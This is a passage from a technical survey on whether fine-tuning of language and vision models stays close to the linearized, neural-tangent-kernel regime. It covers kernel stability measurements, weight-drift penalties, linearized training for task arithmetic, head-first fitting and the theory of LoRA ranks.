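Fine-tuning can depart from the linearized model even when the kernel is almost perfectly stable. Suppose all tangent feature vectors have length 1 and a cosine of only 0.01 with the total weight change, which is plausible in a space with millions of dimensions. Suppose also that each vector gradually gains an extra component of 0.01 along that direction as the weights move. The kernel entries then change by only 0.0003, but by the end of training the output is twice as sensitive to movement in that direction as it was at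 the start, and its total change is 1.5 times what the linearized model predicts. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the linearized model is therefore a more direct test than measuring kernel change, because the linearized model's error depends on exactly the part of the feature change that affects the output.

A similarity above 0.99 also needs a baseline. If two unrelated pretrained models gave kernels with a similarity of 0.98 on the same inputs, a value of 0.99 after fine-tuning would be weak evidence that the kernel had stayed the same. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the learning rate for Llama by ten, the similarity after fifty passes fell only from 0.9989 to 0.9983. Such a small change could mean either that the kernel is very stable or that the measure is insensitive.

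### Hidden states and weight drift

In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen tested for laziness in LLaMA-3-8B by measuring how far its weights moved and whether a kernel kept its direction. They fine-tuned the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. In each group of weights, the average change was below 1.1% of the weights' original size. The matrices that determine which tokens the attention mechanism draws on moved least, by 0.2% to 0.5%, and those that carry the content it retrieves moved most, by about 1%.

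Kowsher and Chen warn that such figures are only indirect evidence, because small weight changes can still rotate the kernel. The change in the tangent features is roughly the model's curvature times the weight change, so a small weight change doesn't guarantee a stable kernel unless the curvature is also modest. A small weight change can also change behavior substantially. When they trained the same model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its accuracy rose from 44% to 76%.

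For that reason they also compared kernels before and after training, using the same cosine measure as Wang and colleagues. They used four layers and five positions in the text, and trained through only 100 positions of each sequence, the memory-saving method the paper proposes. On BoolQ the similarity was above 0.95 in every case, with a median of 0.980. On ARC-Challenge it was lower, between 0.92 and 0.97.

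Each entry of this kernel is the inner product of two inputs' hidden states, the activations at a given layer and position. It involves no gradients, so it is not the eNTK. It would be the tangent kernel if only a linear output layer on top of those activations were trainable. When all the weights are trainable, it measures whether one layer's representation has stayed similar, but the example with three weights showed that a layer's activations can stay the same while the eNTK triples. Kowsher and Chen do not claim exact laziness, and they describe their kernel theory as a guide to design rather than an exact account of training.

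Weight drift is also small in other measurements. *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model* (2023) reports a change of about 1% of the weights' norm. It also finds that a Taylor expansion is acceptably accurate over distances of that size, but the expansion includes the second-order term and is taken around the fine-tuned weights, so it does not test the linearized model. In *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024), the average distance is 0.25%, and the first-order expansion has negligible error. Each training run in that paper starts from a model already trained on all the tasks together and continues on a subset of them. With so little left to learn, the theory would predict a good linear approximation.

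### Model size and length of training

The theory predicts that the kernel approximation becomes more accurate with width, so larger models should be closer to linear. The available measurements are consistent with good linear approximations in large models, but they do not show that the approximation improves with size. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports negligible first-order errors for models with 7 to 34 billion weights. On SST-2, the error was 0.008 for DeepSeek-LLM-7B and 0.018 for Llama-3.1-8B. These errors are small only if fine-tuning changed the output by much more. If the output changed by 0.02, an error of 0.018 would be 90% of the change.

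A more practical test is to use the linear approximation to predict the results of fine-tuning. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) uses it to estimate how well Llama models with up to 8 billion weights will perform after training on various combinations of three datasets. The correlation between estimated and actual performance was at most 0.6, so the estimates accounted for at most 36% of the variance.

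In Wang and colleagues' table, the smallest model had the most stable kernel when all weights were trainable, the opposite of the predicted order. This is weak evidence against the prediction because the four models also differ in their data and training methods. A proper test would need models that differ only in width, which the test of the natural-task premise also lacked.

The kernel usually changed more in longer training runs on RoBERTa with gradient descent. Runs with 64 examples per class were allowed four times as many steps as those with 16. With the larger training set, the kernel's mean relative change rose from 0.39 to 0.66 on SST-2, from 0.14 to 0.37 on MR and from 0.65 to 1.41 on MRPC, but fell slightly on MPQA. The longer runs also had more data, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

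In the larger models, most of the change seems to come early. Kowsher and Chen found that nearly all the change on ARC-Challenge happened in the first of four passes over the data, and the average similarity moved by only 0.0015 after that. Wang and colleagues saw almost no further change over fifty passes on financial sentiment. In their medical runs, however, Llama's similarity fell from 0.9991 after one pass to 0.9938 after ten, and Qwen's fell from 0.9992 to 0.9789. Repeated passes over a small dataset are also a limited test of longer training, because once the model fits the examples, their output derivatives are small and the weights change little.

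Theorists have begun to assume that the kernel is stable. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives how a model's alignment changes during supervised fine-tuning by assuming that the relative structure of the kernel stays approximately the same. The paper cites earlier experiments on full fine-tuning of base models over limited training lengths to support this assumption.

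## Experiments that make fine-tuning more or less linear

Measurements of an ordinary training run can show that fine-tuning left the linear regime, but not whether leaving it was necessary for accuracy. To find out, researchers have changed the training procedure to make fine-tuning more linear and measured the effect on accuracy. Some penalize movement away from the pretrained weights. Others train the linearized model instead of the original, or fit a new classification layer before training the rest of the network.

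### A penalty on moving the weights

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add the term $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the loss, so that each step also pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. They skip the pull whenever it would raise the training loss. In their theory, this guarantees that the error never grows.

The theory assumes squared loss and gradient descent with very small steps. Let $E$ be the size of the pretrained model's error on the training set, $L$ the fastest rate at which the outputs can change as the weights move, and $M$ the fastest rate at which the gradients can change. The weights then satisfy

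$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le 2LE\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

Without a penalty, the right-hand side becomes $2LEt$ and grows for as long as training continues. With one, it never exceeds $2LE/\lambda$.

The other bound concerns the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of a linearized model, with weights $\bar\theta_t$, trained separately for the same time:

$$\|f(X;\theta_t)-f_{\text{lin}}(X;\bar\theta_t)\|\le 2L^2E\left(\frac{4ME}{\lambda}+1\right)\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right)$$

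Even with a penalty, this bound keeps growing with training time and soon becomes useless. Neither model's error ever exceeds $E$, so their outputs can never differ by more than $2E$. Under a strong penalty the bound is about $2L^2Et$, which reaches $2E$ at $t=1/L^2$. At that time, even the part of the error that the linearized model reduces fastest is still at least 14% of its original size.

The "+1" in the bound arises because the proof applies the penalty to the real model but not to the linearized one. A very strong penalty therefore keeps the real model from changing much while the linearized model learns the task, so the two diverge even if the real model is perfectly linear. The gap between them reflects both the model's curvature and the difference between the two training objectives.

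The researchers tested the penalty by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA, cross-entropy loss and a variant of Adam. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or not.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | SST-2: weight change | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: accuracy | CoLA: output gap | CoLA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 | 1.06 | 74.6 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 | 1.12 | 79.6 |
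| 2 | 0.42 | 2.96 | 92.4 | 1.25 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 | 1.27 | 80.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 | 1.28 | 80.2 |
| none | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 | 1.47 | 79.7 |

The penalty reliably keeps the weights closer to their starting point, but its effect on linearity is less clear. On SST-2, the output gap rose as the penalty fell from 50 to 0.1, but dropped to 2.79 with no penalty. The unpenalized model was closer to its linear counterpart than the models with penalties of 2, 1 and 0.1 were to theirs, although its weights had moved up to six times as far. On CoLA, the gap was smaller with every penalty than with none.

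A penalty of 50 made the weight change on SST-2 almost nine times smaller, but the gap between the fine-tuned and linearized models shrank by only 39%. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the gap should have shrunk by a factor of more than 70 if curvature were the only cause. If the experiments follow the proof in leaving the linearized model unpenalized, much of the remaining gap may come from training the two models on different objectives. Putting the fine-tuned weights into the Taylor expansion, as Malladi and colleagues did, would have avoided this problem.

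A penalty of 10 reduced the weight change on SST-2 by 87% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, which is within sampling error for a validation set of 872 sentences. Most of the weight change in ordinary fine-tuning is therefore unnecessary for this task. But SST-2 was already one of the most linear tasks in the RoBERTa measurements. The entailment tasks would have been a harder test because the linear approximation failed on them, but the sweep does not include them.

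*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* analyzes only the penalized procedure, as an appendix states. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning sometimes has a similar effect without an explicit penalty, but they leave the question open.

### Whether the condition number predicts results

If fine-tuning is close to kernel regression, the kernel at the pretrained weights should help predict how well fine-tuning will work. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues propose the kernel matrix's condition number as a predictor. This is the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding $\sigma=10^{-4}$ to both. A low condition number is supposed to indicate lower loss and higher accuracy.

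Their theorem does not really support this rule. It places the training loss of the kernel regression between two limits:

$$\left(\frac{\sigma\|y\|}{\sigma+\lambda_{\max}}\right)^2\le \text{loss}\le\left(\frac{\sigma\|y\|}{\sigma+\lambda_{\min}}\right)^2$$

In their experiments, $\lambda_{\min}$ is almost always close to zero. The upper limit is then about $\|y\|^2$, the loss of a model that outputs zero for every input, and the condition number depends almost entirely on $\lambda_{\max}$. A larger $\lambda_{\max}$ raises the condition number but reduces the lower limit, so the theorem allows a *lower* loss when the condition number is high.

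The experiments compute each kernel from 32 random training examples. On SST-2, four choices of which matrices to train gave condition numbers of 451, 5,195, 6,413 and 6,792, with accuracies of 83.6, 83.5, 82.8 and 82.7. Accuracy fell as the condition number rose, as predicted, but the whole range in accuracy amounts to eight sentences. On Yelp reviews, the condition number varied from 39 to 4,167 while accuracy stayed between 88.20 and 88.24, and the configuration with the highest condition number was also the most accurate. Condition numbers also vary with the examples sampled. Five samples in one configuration gave values from 26 to 37, so a difference as small as that between 6,413 and 6,792 means little.

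The pattern looks better across datasets. When the same matrices were trained on each dataset, the condition number fell from 2,320 for CoLA to 451 for SST-2, 39 for Yelp and 10 for IMDb film reviews, while accuracy rose in that order from 73 to 89. However, the datasets also differ in text length, size and difficulty, and four datasets are too few to tell whether the kernel or these differences explain the accuracy. In OPT-125M, a small generative model, IMDb had a lower condition number than Yelp (210 against 310), but its accuracy was 12 points lower.

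Computing the kernel for CoLA takes 33 seconds, compared with 187 for fine-tuning, so a reliable predictor based on it would be useful. The evidence so far suggests at most that the predictor can separate easy datasets from hard ones. Choosing which layers to train requires comparisons within a dataset, where the differences in accuracy are too small to test the predictor.

### Training the linearized model itself

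Training the linearized model rules out the nonlinear training that a penalty only discourages. The training program keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. For each input, it adds the pretrained output to the rate at which that output changes along the current weight change $\theta-\theta_0$. This rate is a Jacobian-vector product, which can be computed without storing the tangent features.

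Much of the early work used image models. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts that name the possible classes, so fine-tuning needs no new classification layer, as in prompt-based fine-tuning. They trained the image part of three CLIP models on eight datasets, including cars, traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits. They estimate that linearized training takes about twice the computation and memory of ordinary training, and that running the finished model takes two to three times as long.

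Some experiments on linearity came from research on task arithmetic, a way of combining fine-tuned models without further training. A task vector is a model's fine-tuned weights minus its pretrained weights. Adding the task vectors for several tasks to the pretrained weights often gives a single model that can do all of them, and subtracting a task vector can make the model worse at that task. One popular explanation for these results was that fine-tuning is nearly linear, so adding weight changes also adds their effects on the output.

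The table gives the average accuracy over the eight datasets after adding all eight task vectors. "Linearized afterwards" means the researchers fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way and then put the resulting task vectors into the Taylor expansion.

| Model | Pretrained | Ordinary | Linearized afterwards | Trained linearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4 | 71.4 | 57.1 | 76.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 75.5 | 65.0 | 81.3 |
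| ViT-L/14 | 64.4 | 85.1 | 75.2 | 88.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP was clearly not linear, since removing the nonlinear part of the merged model lowered its score by 10 to 14 points. Yet models trained linearly from the start scored 3.4 to 5.8 points higher when merged than ordinary fine-tuned models did.

Linear training lowers accuracy somewhat on individual tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also report each merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. Dividing the merged accuracy by this percentage gives a rough estimate of the average single-task accuracy. For ViT-B/32, the estimate is about 93% with ordinary fine-tuning, 90% with linear training and 70% for the ordinary model linearized afterwards. For the other two models, linear training lowers the estimate by about a point or less. Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023) likewise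 found linearized Transformers comparable to ordinary ones on image classification in *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*, using a method that needs only a single forward pass.

Training ViT-B/32 linearly scored 20 points higher than linearizing it after ordinary fine-tuning, so a failed linearization test doesn't show that a model's tangent features are inadequate for a task. Here the tangent features contained almost everything needed for these tasks, but ordinary training reached a solution that used the network's nonlinearity.

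Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw the gaps narrow in larger models and attribute this to each weight having to move less when there are more weights. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap also narrowed from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16, which have the same width and depth and nearly the same number of weights. The two models differ mainly in the size of their image patches. ViT-B/16 starts out more accurate, so it may just have less to learn.

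### Why linear models combine better

In the two-weight model $f(x)=abx$, adding two task vectors can change the output by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one task vector raises $a$ from 1 to 1.5 and another raises $b$ from 1 to 1.5. Each alone raises the output at $x=1$ by 0.5, but together they raise it by 1.25, because the model multiplies $a$ and $b$. In the linearized model, the combined increase is 1.

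Linearity removes this kind of interference but not all interference. Adding a task vector $\tau$ to a linearized model changes the output on every input $x$ by $\langle\phi(x),\tau\rangle$, so the tasks stay separate only if this product is near zero on inputs from other tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this property weight disentanglement and found that it comes from pretraining. When they linearly trained ViT-B/32 from random weights, the single-task models averaged 27.8% accuracy, but the merged model scored 3.8%, no better than before training.

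Subtracting a task vector gave a similar result. In ViT-B/32, it lowered average accuracy on the target task from 48.4% to 24.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 10.9% with linear training. Accuracy on ImageNet, used as a check on general ability, was about 61% in both cases. The drop in target-task accuracy does not establish that the model lost the underlying information.

### Linear training in language models

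*Parameter Efficient Multi-task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization* (2023) linearizes only the small adapter modules added for fine-tuning, such as LoRA matrices. It reports that this produces better merged models than ordinary adapter training and takes less computation than full linearization. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes linearized fine-tuning as a way to obtain task vectors and compare tasks.

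*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) has the best numbers for language. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base, a model that turns one text into another, on six entailment datasets, including MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and RTE. They then added the six task vectors, either at full strength or scaled by the common factor that worked best on validation data. Figures marked "about" in the table are again estimates from the normalized scores.

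| Training | Each task alone | Merged, best scaling | Merged, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.9 | 75.7 | 65.5 |
| Linear | about 83 | 76.9 | 76.1 |
| Linear, with a penalty on interference | about 80 | 78.7 | 78.6 |

Linear training lowered scores on individual tasks by about 3 points. It improved the merged model by 10.6 points when the task vectors were added at full strength, but by only 1.2 points with the best scaling. Scaling the task vectors down keeps the weights closer to $\theta_0$, where the cross-terms are small, so tuning the scale already gives ordinary models much of the benefit of linearity.

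A loss of 3 points is surprisingly small for entailment, where linearizing RoBERTa after fine-tuning lost most of the improvement. But the comparison is biased toward linear training, because the standard T5 models had already been trained on the supervised tasks MNLI, QNLI and RTE during pretraining and had less left to learn. Linear training on entailment data that is new to the model would be a better test.

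The interference penalty in the last row relies on the kernel account. In a linearized model, the damage a task vector $\tau$ does to another task is the average of $\langle\phi(x),\tau\rangle^2$ over the other task's inputs. This average depends on the data only through products of tangent features, so one group can compute an approximate summary of those products and share it without sharing any text. The penalty raised the merged accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 78.8% to 86.0%. It brought the merged T5 model to within about a point of its single-task accuracy, although that accuracy was lower.

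Training only the attention layers may give some of the effect of linearization with less compute. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) does this with CLIP and reports merged models that were less sensitive to scaling than either ordinary or linearized ones. Porrello and colleagues describe this method as inducing kernel-like behavior, but their results are mixed. At full strength, attention-only training of ViT-B/32 gave a merged accuracy of 22.5%, below both ordinary fine-tuning (32.0%) and the pretrained model (48.4%), while linear training gave 76.7%. On T5 with the best scaling, attention-only training scored 72.9, almost 3 points below ordinary fine-tuning. If training attention alone makes a model more linear, the effect is much weaker than that of linearization.

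*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a separate weight change for each preference objective in a linearized model, so that users can adjust the mix of objectives after training.

### Fitting the new layer first

Developers often train the new classification layer alone before they fine-tune the whole network. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) uses the kernel to explain why this changes the pretrained activations less than training the whole network from the start.

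Write the model as $f(x)=Vh(x)+b$, where $h(x)$ is the last layer's activations and $V$ is the new layer's weight matrix, or head. With several classes, the kernel between two inputs is itself a small matrix, with an entry for each pair of classes. It splits into two parts:

$$K(x,x')=\big(\langle h(x),h(x')\rangle+1\big)I+V\,J(x)\,J(x')^\top V^\top$$

Here $J(x)$ is the gradient of the activations with respect to the rest of the network's weights, and $I$ is the identity matrix. One part describes learning through the head, with the activations held fixed. The other describes learning through changes in the activations, and it contains $V$ twice.

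Suppose the head $V$ becomes ten times larger. A gradient step of a given size then changes the activations ten times as much. When the activation part dominates the kernel, the output changes a hundred times as much, so the activations need to move only a tenth as far to change the output by a fixed amount. If the head part dominates, most of the output change comes from the head, and enlarging $V$ can initially make the activations move more.

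On CB, a small three-way entailment dataset, the head part of RoBERTa-base's kernel had size 51 and the activation part had size 14 when the head was random. Fitting the head before full training increased the head's norm from 0.95 to 24.8 and the size of the activation part to 7,250. If these sizes are treated as single numbers, the activations would have to move roughly a quarter as far as with a random head to produce the same change in output. A well-fitted head also makes errors smaller at the start of full training, so the updates are smaller.

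The measurements agree with the direction of this prediction. With LoRA on RTE, the activations moved 10.6 from a random head and 4.6 from a fitted one. Ordinary full fine-tuning moved them about 22 on both CB and RTE, and Tomihari and Sato report a smaller change when they fitted the head first. Activations for different RTE inputs were almost parallel in the pretrained model, with an average cosine of 0.996, and full fine-tuning from a random head reduced this to 0.26.

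These comparisons alone cannot separate the effect of the head's size from that of its accuracy, because fitting the head increases both. Tomihari and Sato therefore rescaled the head before training the rest of the network. A larger head almost always led to smaller changes in the activations, whether the head was random or fitted. Fitted heads still gave smaller changes than random ones, especially when the norm was large, so both size and fit seem to matter. Enlarging a fitted head also makes the model more confident, which reduces the output derivatives on examples it already classifies correctly. That can't explain the result for random heads, because enlarging them makes the model confidently wrong about as often as confidently right.

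Rescaling the head multiplies the model's output by a constant, apart from the bias. This is close to the method Chizat and colleagues used to make almost any smooth model lazy, so it is reasonable to expect training with a large head to be closer to linear. However, Tomihari and Sato measured changes in activations, not the error of the linearized model. Fitting the head first also does not guarantee kernel behavior. Malladi and colleagues fitted it first in their experiments without a prompt, and kernel regression still performed much worse than fine-tuning.

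At the start of full training on CB, the activation part accounted for 20% of the predicted output change with a random head and 100% with a fitted one. The 100% is largely a consequence of fitting the head, which means training it until its own gradient is close to zero, so it contributes almost nothing at the next step. The kernel regression scores on CB are more meaningful: 86.3% with a fitted head and 79.8% with a random one, although the difference is only about four of the 56 test examples.

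A large head can make a model overconfident. On RTE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only slightly larger with a fitted head (21.7 points) than without one (21.2), but the largest gap at any confidence level was 64 points with the fitted head and 53 without. Dividing the model's scores by a constant chosen on validation data reduced the average gap to about 5 points in both cases.

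### Separating what training does from what it needs

When an ordinary fine-tuning run fails the linearization test, training the linearized model can show whether the tangent features were still adequate for the task. They mostly were for CLIP, and they appear to have been for T5 on entailment, though that result depends on what T5 had already learned in pretraining. Linear training scores 1 to 4 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning, and this gap is an estimate of what feature learning adds. The estimate may be too high for CLIP, because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reused settings designed for ordinary fine-tuning without searching for better ones.

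Merging models also shows that ordinary and linear training of T5 reach similar scores through different weight changes. The two methods give models within about 3 points of each other on individual tasks, but merging each method's task vectors at full strength produces models more than 10 points apart.

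## Low-rank adapters

LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. A $768 \times 768$ matrix holds 589,824 weights. At rank 8, $B$ is $768 \times 8$ and $A$ is $8 \times 768$, so together they hold 12,288 weights, about 2% as many. LoRA still often performs as well as full fine-tuning. The kernel account could explain this, because the two methods have nearly the same kernel at the start of training.

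### The kernel at the start of training

Let $z$ be the vector that a layer receives, so that the layer computes $h=(W+BA)z$, and let $g=\partial f/\partial h$ be the gradient of the model's output with respect to $h$. Full fine-tuning uses the gradient $\nabla_W f=g z^\top$. For LoRA, suppose that $B$ starts random and $A$ starts at zero, which leaves the pretrained model's outputs unchanged at first. Then

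$$\nabla_A f=B^\top g z^\top=B^\top\nabla_W f,\qquad \nabla_B f=g\,(Az)^\top=0$$

Only $A$ receives a gradient, and this gradient is the full one after a random projection from 768 rows to 8. For a single matrix, the two kernels are

$$K_{\text{full}}=\langle g,g'\rangle\langle z,z'\rangle,\qquad K_{\text{LoRA}}=\langle B^\top g,\,B^\top g'\rangle\langle z,z'\rangle$$

The LoRA kernel equals the full kernel on average if the entries of $B$ are independent with mean 0 and variance $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank. Malladi and colleagues bound the difference between the two kernels with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a result that random projections roughly preserve inner products.

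(Their definition of LoRA makes $B$ random, as here, but their proof makes $A$ random and $B$ zero, which is also the usual choice in software. The projection then acts on $z$ instead of $g$, and the argument is otherwise the same.)

The derivation is exact for the first training step. To extend it to a whole run, Malladi and colleagues assume that the matrix initialized at zero stays so close to zero that the randomly initialized one barely changes.

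### The error at rank 8

The typical error of the projected inner product is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\|g\|^2\|g'\|^2+\langle g,g'\rangle^2}{r}}$$

At rank 8, this is 35% of the product of the two gradients' lengths if the gradients are orthogonal and 50% if they are identical, so the approximation is poor for a single matrix.

The lemma requires a much higher rank. Malladi and colleagues give the condition $r\ge 20c^4\log N/\epsilon^2$, where $N$ is the number of examples, $c$ bounds the squared lengths of $g$ and $z$, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error. With 32 examples, $c=1$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the required rank is about 6,900, nine times the width of RoBERTa-base. At rank 8, their bound on the probability of a large error is above 3,000 for every tolerance below 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that rank.

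Rank 8 may still work, because the lemma covers the worst pair of examples and a model has many adapters. People often adapt two matrices in each of RoBERTa-base's 12 layers, which gives 24 independent random projections whose errors partly cancel. If all 24 matrices contributed equally to the kernel, the typical error would fall to between 7% and 10%. Their contributions are surely unequal, so the true error is probably higher.

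### LoRA, full fine-tuning and their kernels

Malladi and colleagues compared all four methods on six tasks, using prompts and plain gradient descent. These are the average scores with 64 examples per class (F1 for QQP, accuracy for the others).

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Full kernel | LoRA kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| MR | 85.6 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
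| CR | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| QNLI | 72.8 | 73.8 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| RTE | 68.9 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 63.5 |
| QQP | 69.2 | 68.3 | 66.4 | 63.9 |

LoRA scores within 1 point of full fine-tuning on every task, except with 16 examples per class. It then trails by more on the three sentence-pair tasks, including by 5.0 points on QNLI, but scores on those tasks vary by about 3 points between training sets. The two kernels also score similarly, as the theorem predicts.

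On the sentence-pair tasks, however, LoRA is much closer to full fine-tuning than to its own kernel. On QNLI it beats its kernel by 7.8 points and differs from full fine-tuning by 1.0 point. A shared kernel cannot explain why the two methods agree on a task where both do better than their kernels. Malladi and colleagues accept that their theorem accounts for LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning shows kernel behavior. The comparison also leaves out TREC, MNLI, SNLI and MPQA, where the full kernel performed worst.

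### Equal outputs need a larger weight change

The theorem concerns outputs. Two methods with the same kernel can produce the same outputs from very different weights, and a short calculation shows how different they are here. Suppose full fine-tuning in the kernel regime would change $W$ by $D$, a weighted sum of the examples' gradients. With $B$ frozen, LoRA changes $A$ by $B^\top D$, and so changes the layer's weights by

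$$B\,(B^\top D)=BB^\top D$$

The matrix $BB^\top$ keeps only $r$ random directions out of $n$, the number of rows, and stretches each by about $n/r$. The resulting change is about $\sqrt{n/r}$ times as large as $D$, or about 10 times as large for a width of 768 and rank 8.

This weakens the inference from full fine-tuning to LoRA. If the weight change is 10 times as large, the error of the linear approximation could be 100 times as large, unless the model is much less curved along the random directions. Full fine-tuning could then stay in the kernel regime on a task where LoRA does not, even though both start with the same kernel.

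Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA shows kernel behavior when the rank grows in proportion to the width, which avoids the problem by keeping the factor $\sqrt{n/r}$ constant. In practice, however, people use ranks such as 8 or 16 in models of very different widths.

### When both matrices move

LoRA has a second source of nonlinearity, which full fine-tuning lacks. If training changes both matrices, the layer's weights change by

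$$(B+\Delta B)\,\Delta A=B\,\Delta A+\Delta B\,\Delta A$$

The kernel derivation keeps the first term and ignores the second.

For a one-dimensional example, take $f(x)=(w+ba)x$ with $w$ frozen, $b=1$ and $a=0$. Training $w$ directly would be exactly linear. For training $a$ and $b$, the kernel value at $x=1$ is $a^2+b^2$, which starts at 1. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $b^2-a^2$ constant, so once the product $ba$ has reached $\delta$, the kernel value is

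$$a^2+b^2=\sqrt{1+4\delta^2}$$

A change of 0.1 raises the kernel by 2%, and a change of 1 more than doubles it. The increase also depends on the initial size of $b$; starting from $b=0.1$, a change of 0.1 multiplies the kernel by 20. LoRA can therefore leave the lazy regime with respect to its own weights while the network remains exactly linear in the change to $W$.

Some theorists deliberately drop the product term $\Delta B\,\Delta A$. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* initializes both matrices to nonzero values, subtracts their initial product from $W$ to keep the model's initial outputs unchanged, and writes the update as $B_0\,\Delta A+\Delta B\,A_0$. Training then changes both matrices, but the model is still linear in those changes.

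### Local minima in the linearized model

*LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) assumes that the model's output is linear in the change to $W$ and analyzes training both factors of that change. Because the factors are multiplied together, the loss is no longer convex in the trained weights. Gradient descent could therefore get stuck in a spurious local minimum, a point where no small step lowers the loss although a better solution exists.

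Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $C$ the number of outputs. Jang and colleagues first show that full fine-tuning of the linearized model has a best solution whose rank satisfies $r(r+1)/2\le CN$. They then show that LoRA has no spurious local minima if

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2}>CN$$

so a rank of roughly $\sqrt{2CN}$ is enough. The condition comes from counting. The training set imposes $CN$ constraints, one for each output on each example, and a symmetric $r\times r$ matrix has $r(r+1)/2$ free entries. If there are more free entries than constraints, some of the rank is unnecessary.

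For 32 examples and two outputs, $CN$ is 64. The value of $r(r+1)/2$ is 55 at rank 10 and 66 at rank 11, so the smallest sufficient rank is 11. The required rank grows slowly with the number of examples, reaching 200 for 10,000 examples of a two-class task. It becomes impractical for text generation, where 32 examples that each predict one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 require a rank of 1,789.

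The theorem covers a loss with a small random penalty added on the two factors. It holds for almost every choice of that penalty, however small, but does not cover ordinary training, which has no such penalty. Jang and colleagues tested it on a linearized RoBERTa-base with 32 examples, training adapters only in the last layer. On all six language tasks, every run reached the same loss as full fine-tuning of the linearized model. Runs with lower ranks took longer, and the theorem does not cover training speed.

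Even in this linear setting, weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the trained weights, makes LoRA differ from kernel regression. Applying it to both factors is equivalent to penalizing the sum of the singular values of $BA$, which favors low-rank changes. The resulting weight change is generally not a combination of the examples' tangent features, whereas the solution of ridge regression with the eNTK is.

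### The same question without linearization

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, drop the assumption that the model is linear. They assume instead that full fine-tuning has a low-rank global minimum. In a region around that minimum, $\alpha$ measures how strongly the gradient points back towards it, and $\beta$ bounds the curvature of the loss. If $2\alpha>\beta$, every local minimum in the region is global. Otherwise, spurious minima can exist, but they have high rank and lie far from the global minimum, so anyone inspecting the weights would notice, which Kim and colleagues call failing loudly. They argue that LoRA rarely fails because it starts with no change to the weights and weight decay pushes the change towards low rank.

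For RoBERTa-base on SST-2, the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ estimated from 1,000 random samples was 8 at rank 8, 19 at rank 16 and 321 at rank 32. The easy case requires a ratio below 2. At rank 64, $\alpha$ was negative and the theory no longer applied.

A high ratio does not show that a model is nonlinear, although Kim and colleagues describe the easy case as the one where linearization arguments hold. A perfectly linear model also has a high ratio whenever its kernel has very unequal eigenvalues. The negative $\alpha$ is stronger evidence of nonlinearity. If the output were linear in the weight change, cross-entropy would be convex in the weight change, and $\alpha$ could not be negative. RoBERTa-base is therefore noticeably nonlinear somewhere in the region Kim and colleagues sampled, even on SST-2, one of the tasks where fine-tuning looked most linear. The weights may never enter that part of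 the region during training.

The low-rank assumption depends heavily on weight decay. On SST-2, the best solution Kim and colleagues found had rank 749 without weight decay, 107 with a decay of 0.001 and 5 with 0.005. They found a spurious minimum when they started LoRA from large random values instead of zero. As predicted, it had high rank, large weights and poor accuracy.

### Learning a direction that the kernel cannot

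Dayi and Chen (2024), in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels*, study a case where the network is too nonlinear for kernel regression to describe fine-tuning. The pretrained model is a two-layer network, $f(x)=\lambda^\top\sigma(Wx)$, whose first layer has $k$ neurons with unit weight vectors. The target is the same network with first-layer weights $W+\xi\,c\,u^\top$, where $c$ and $u$ are unit vectors. Fine-tuning has to find this rank-1 change from random inputs labeled by the target.

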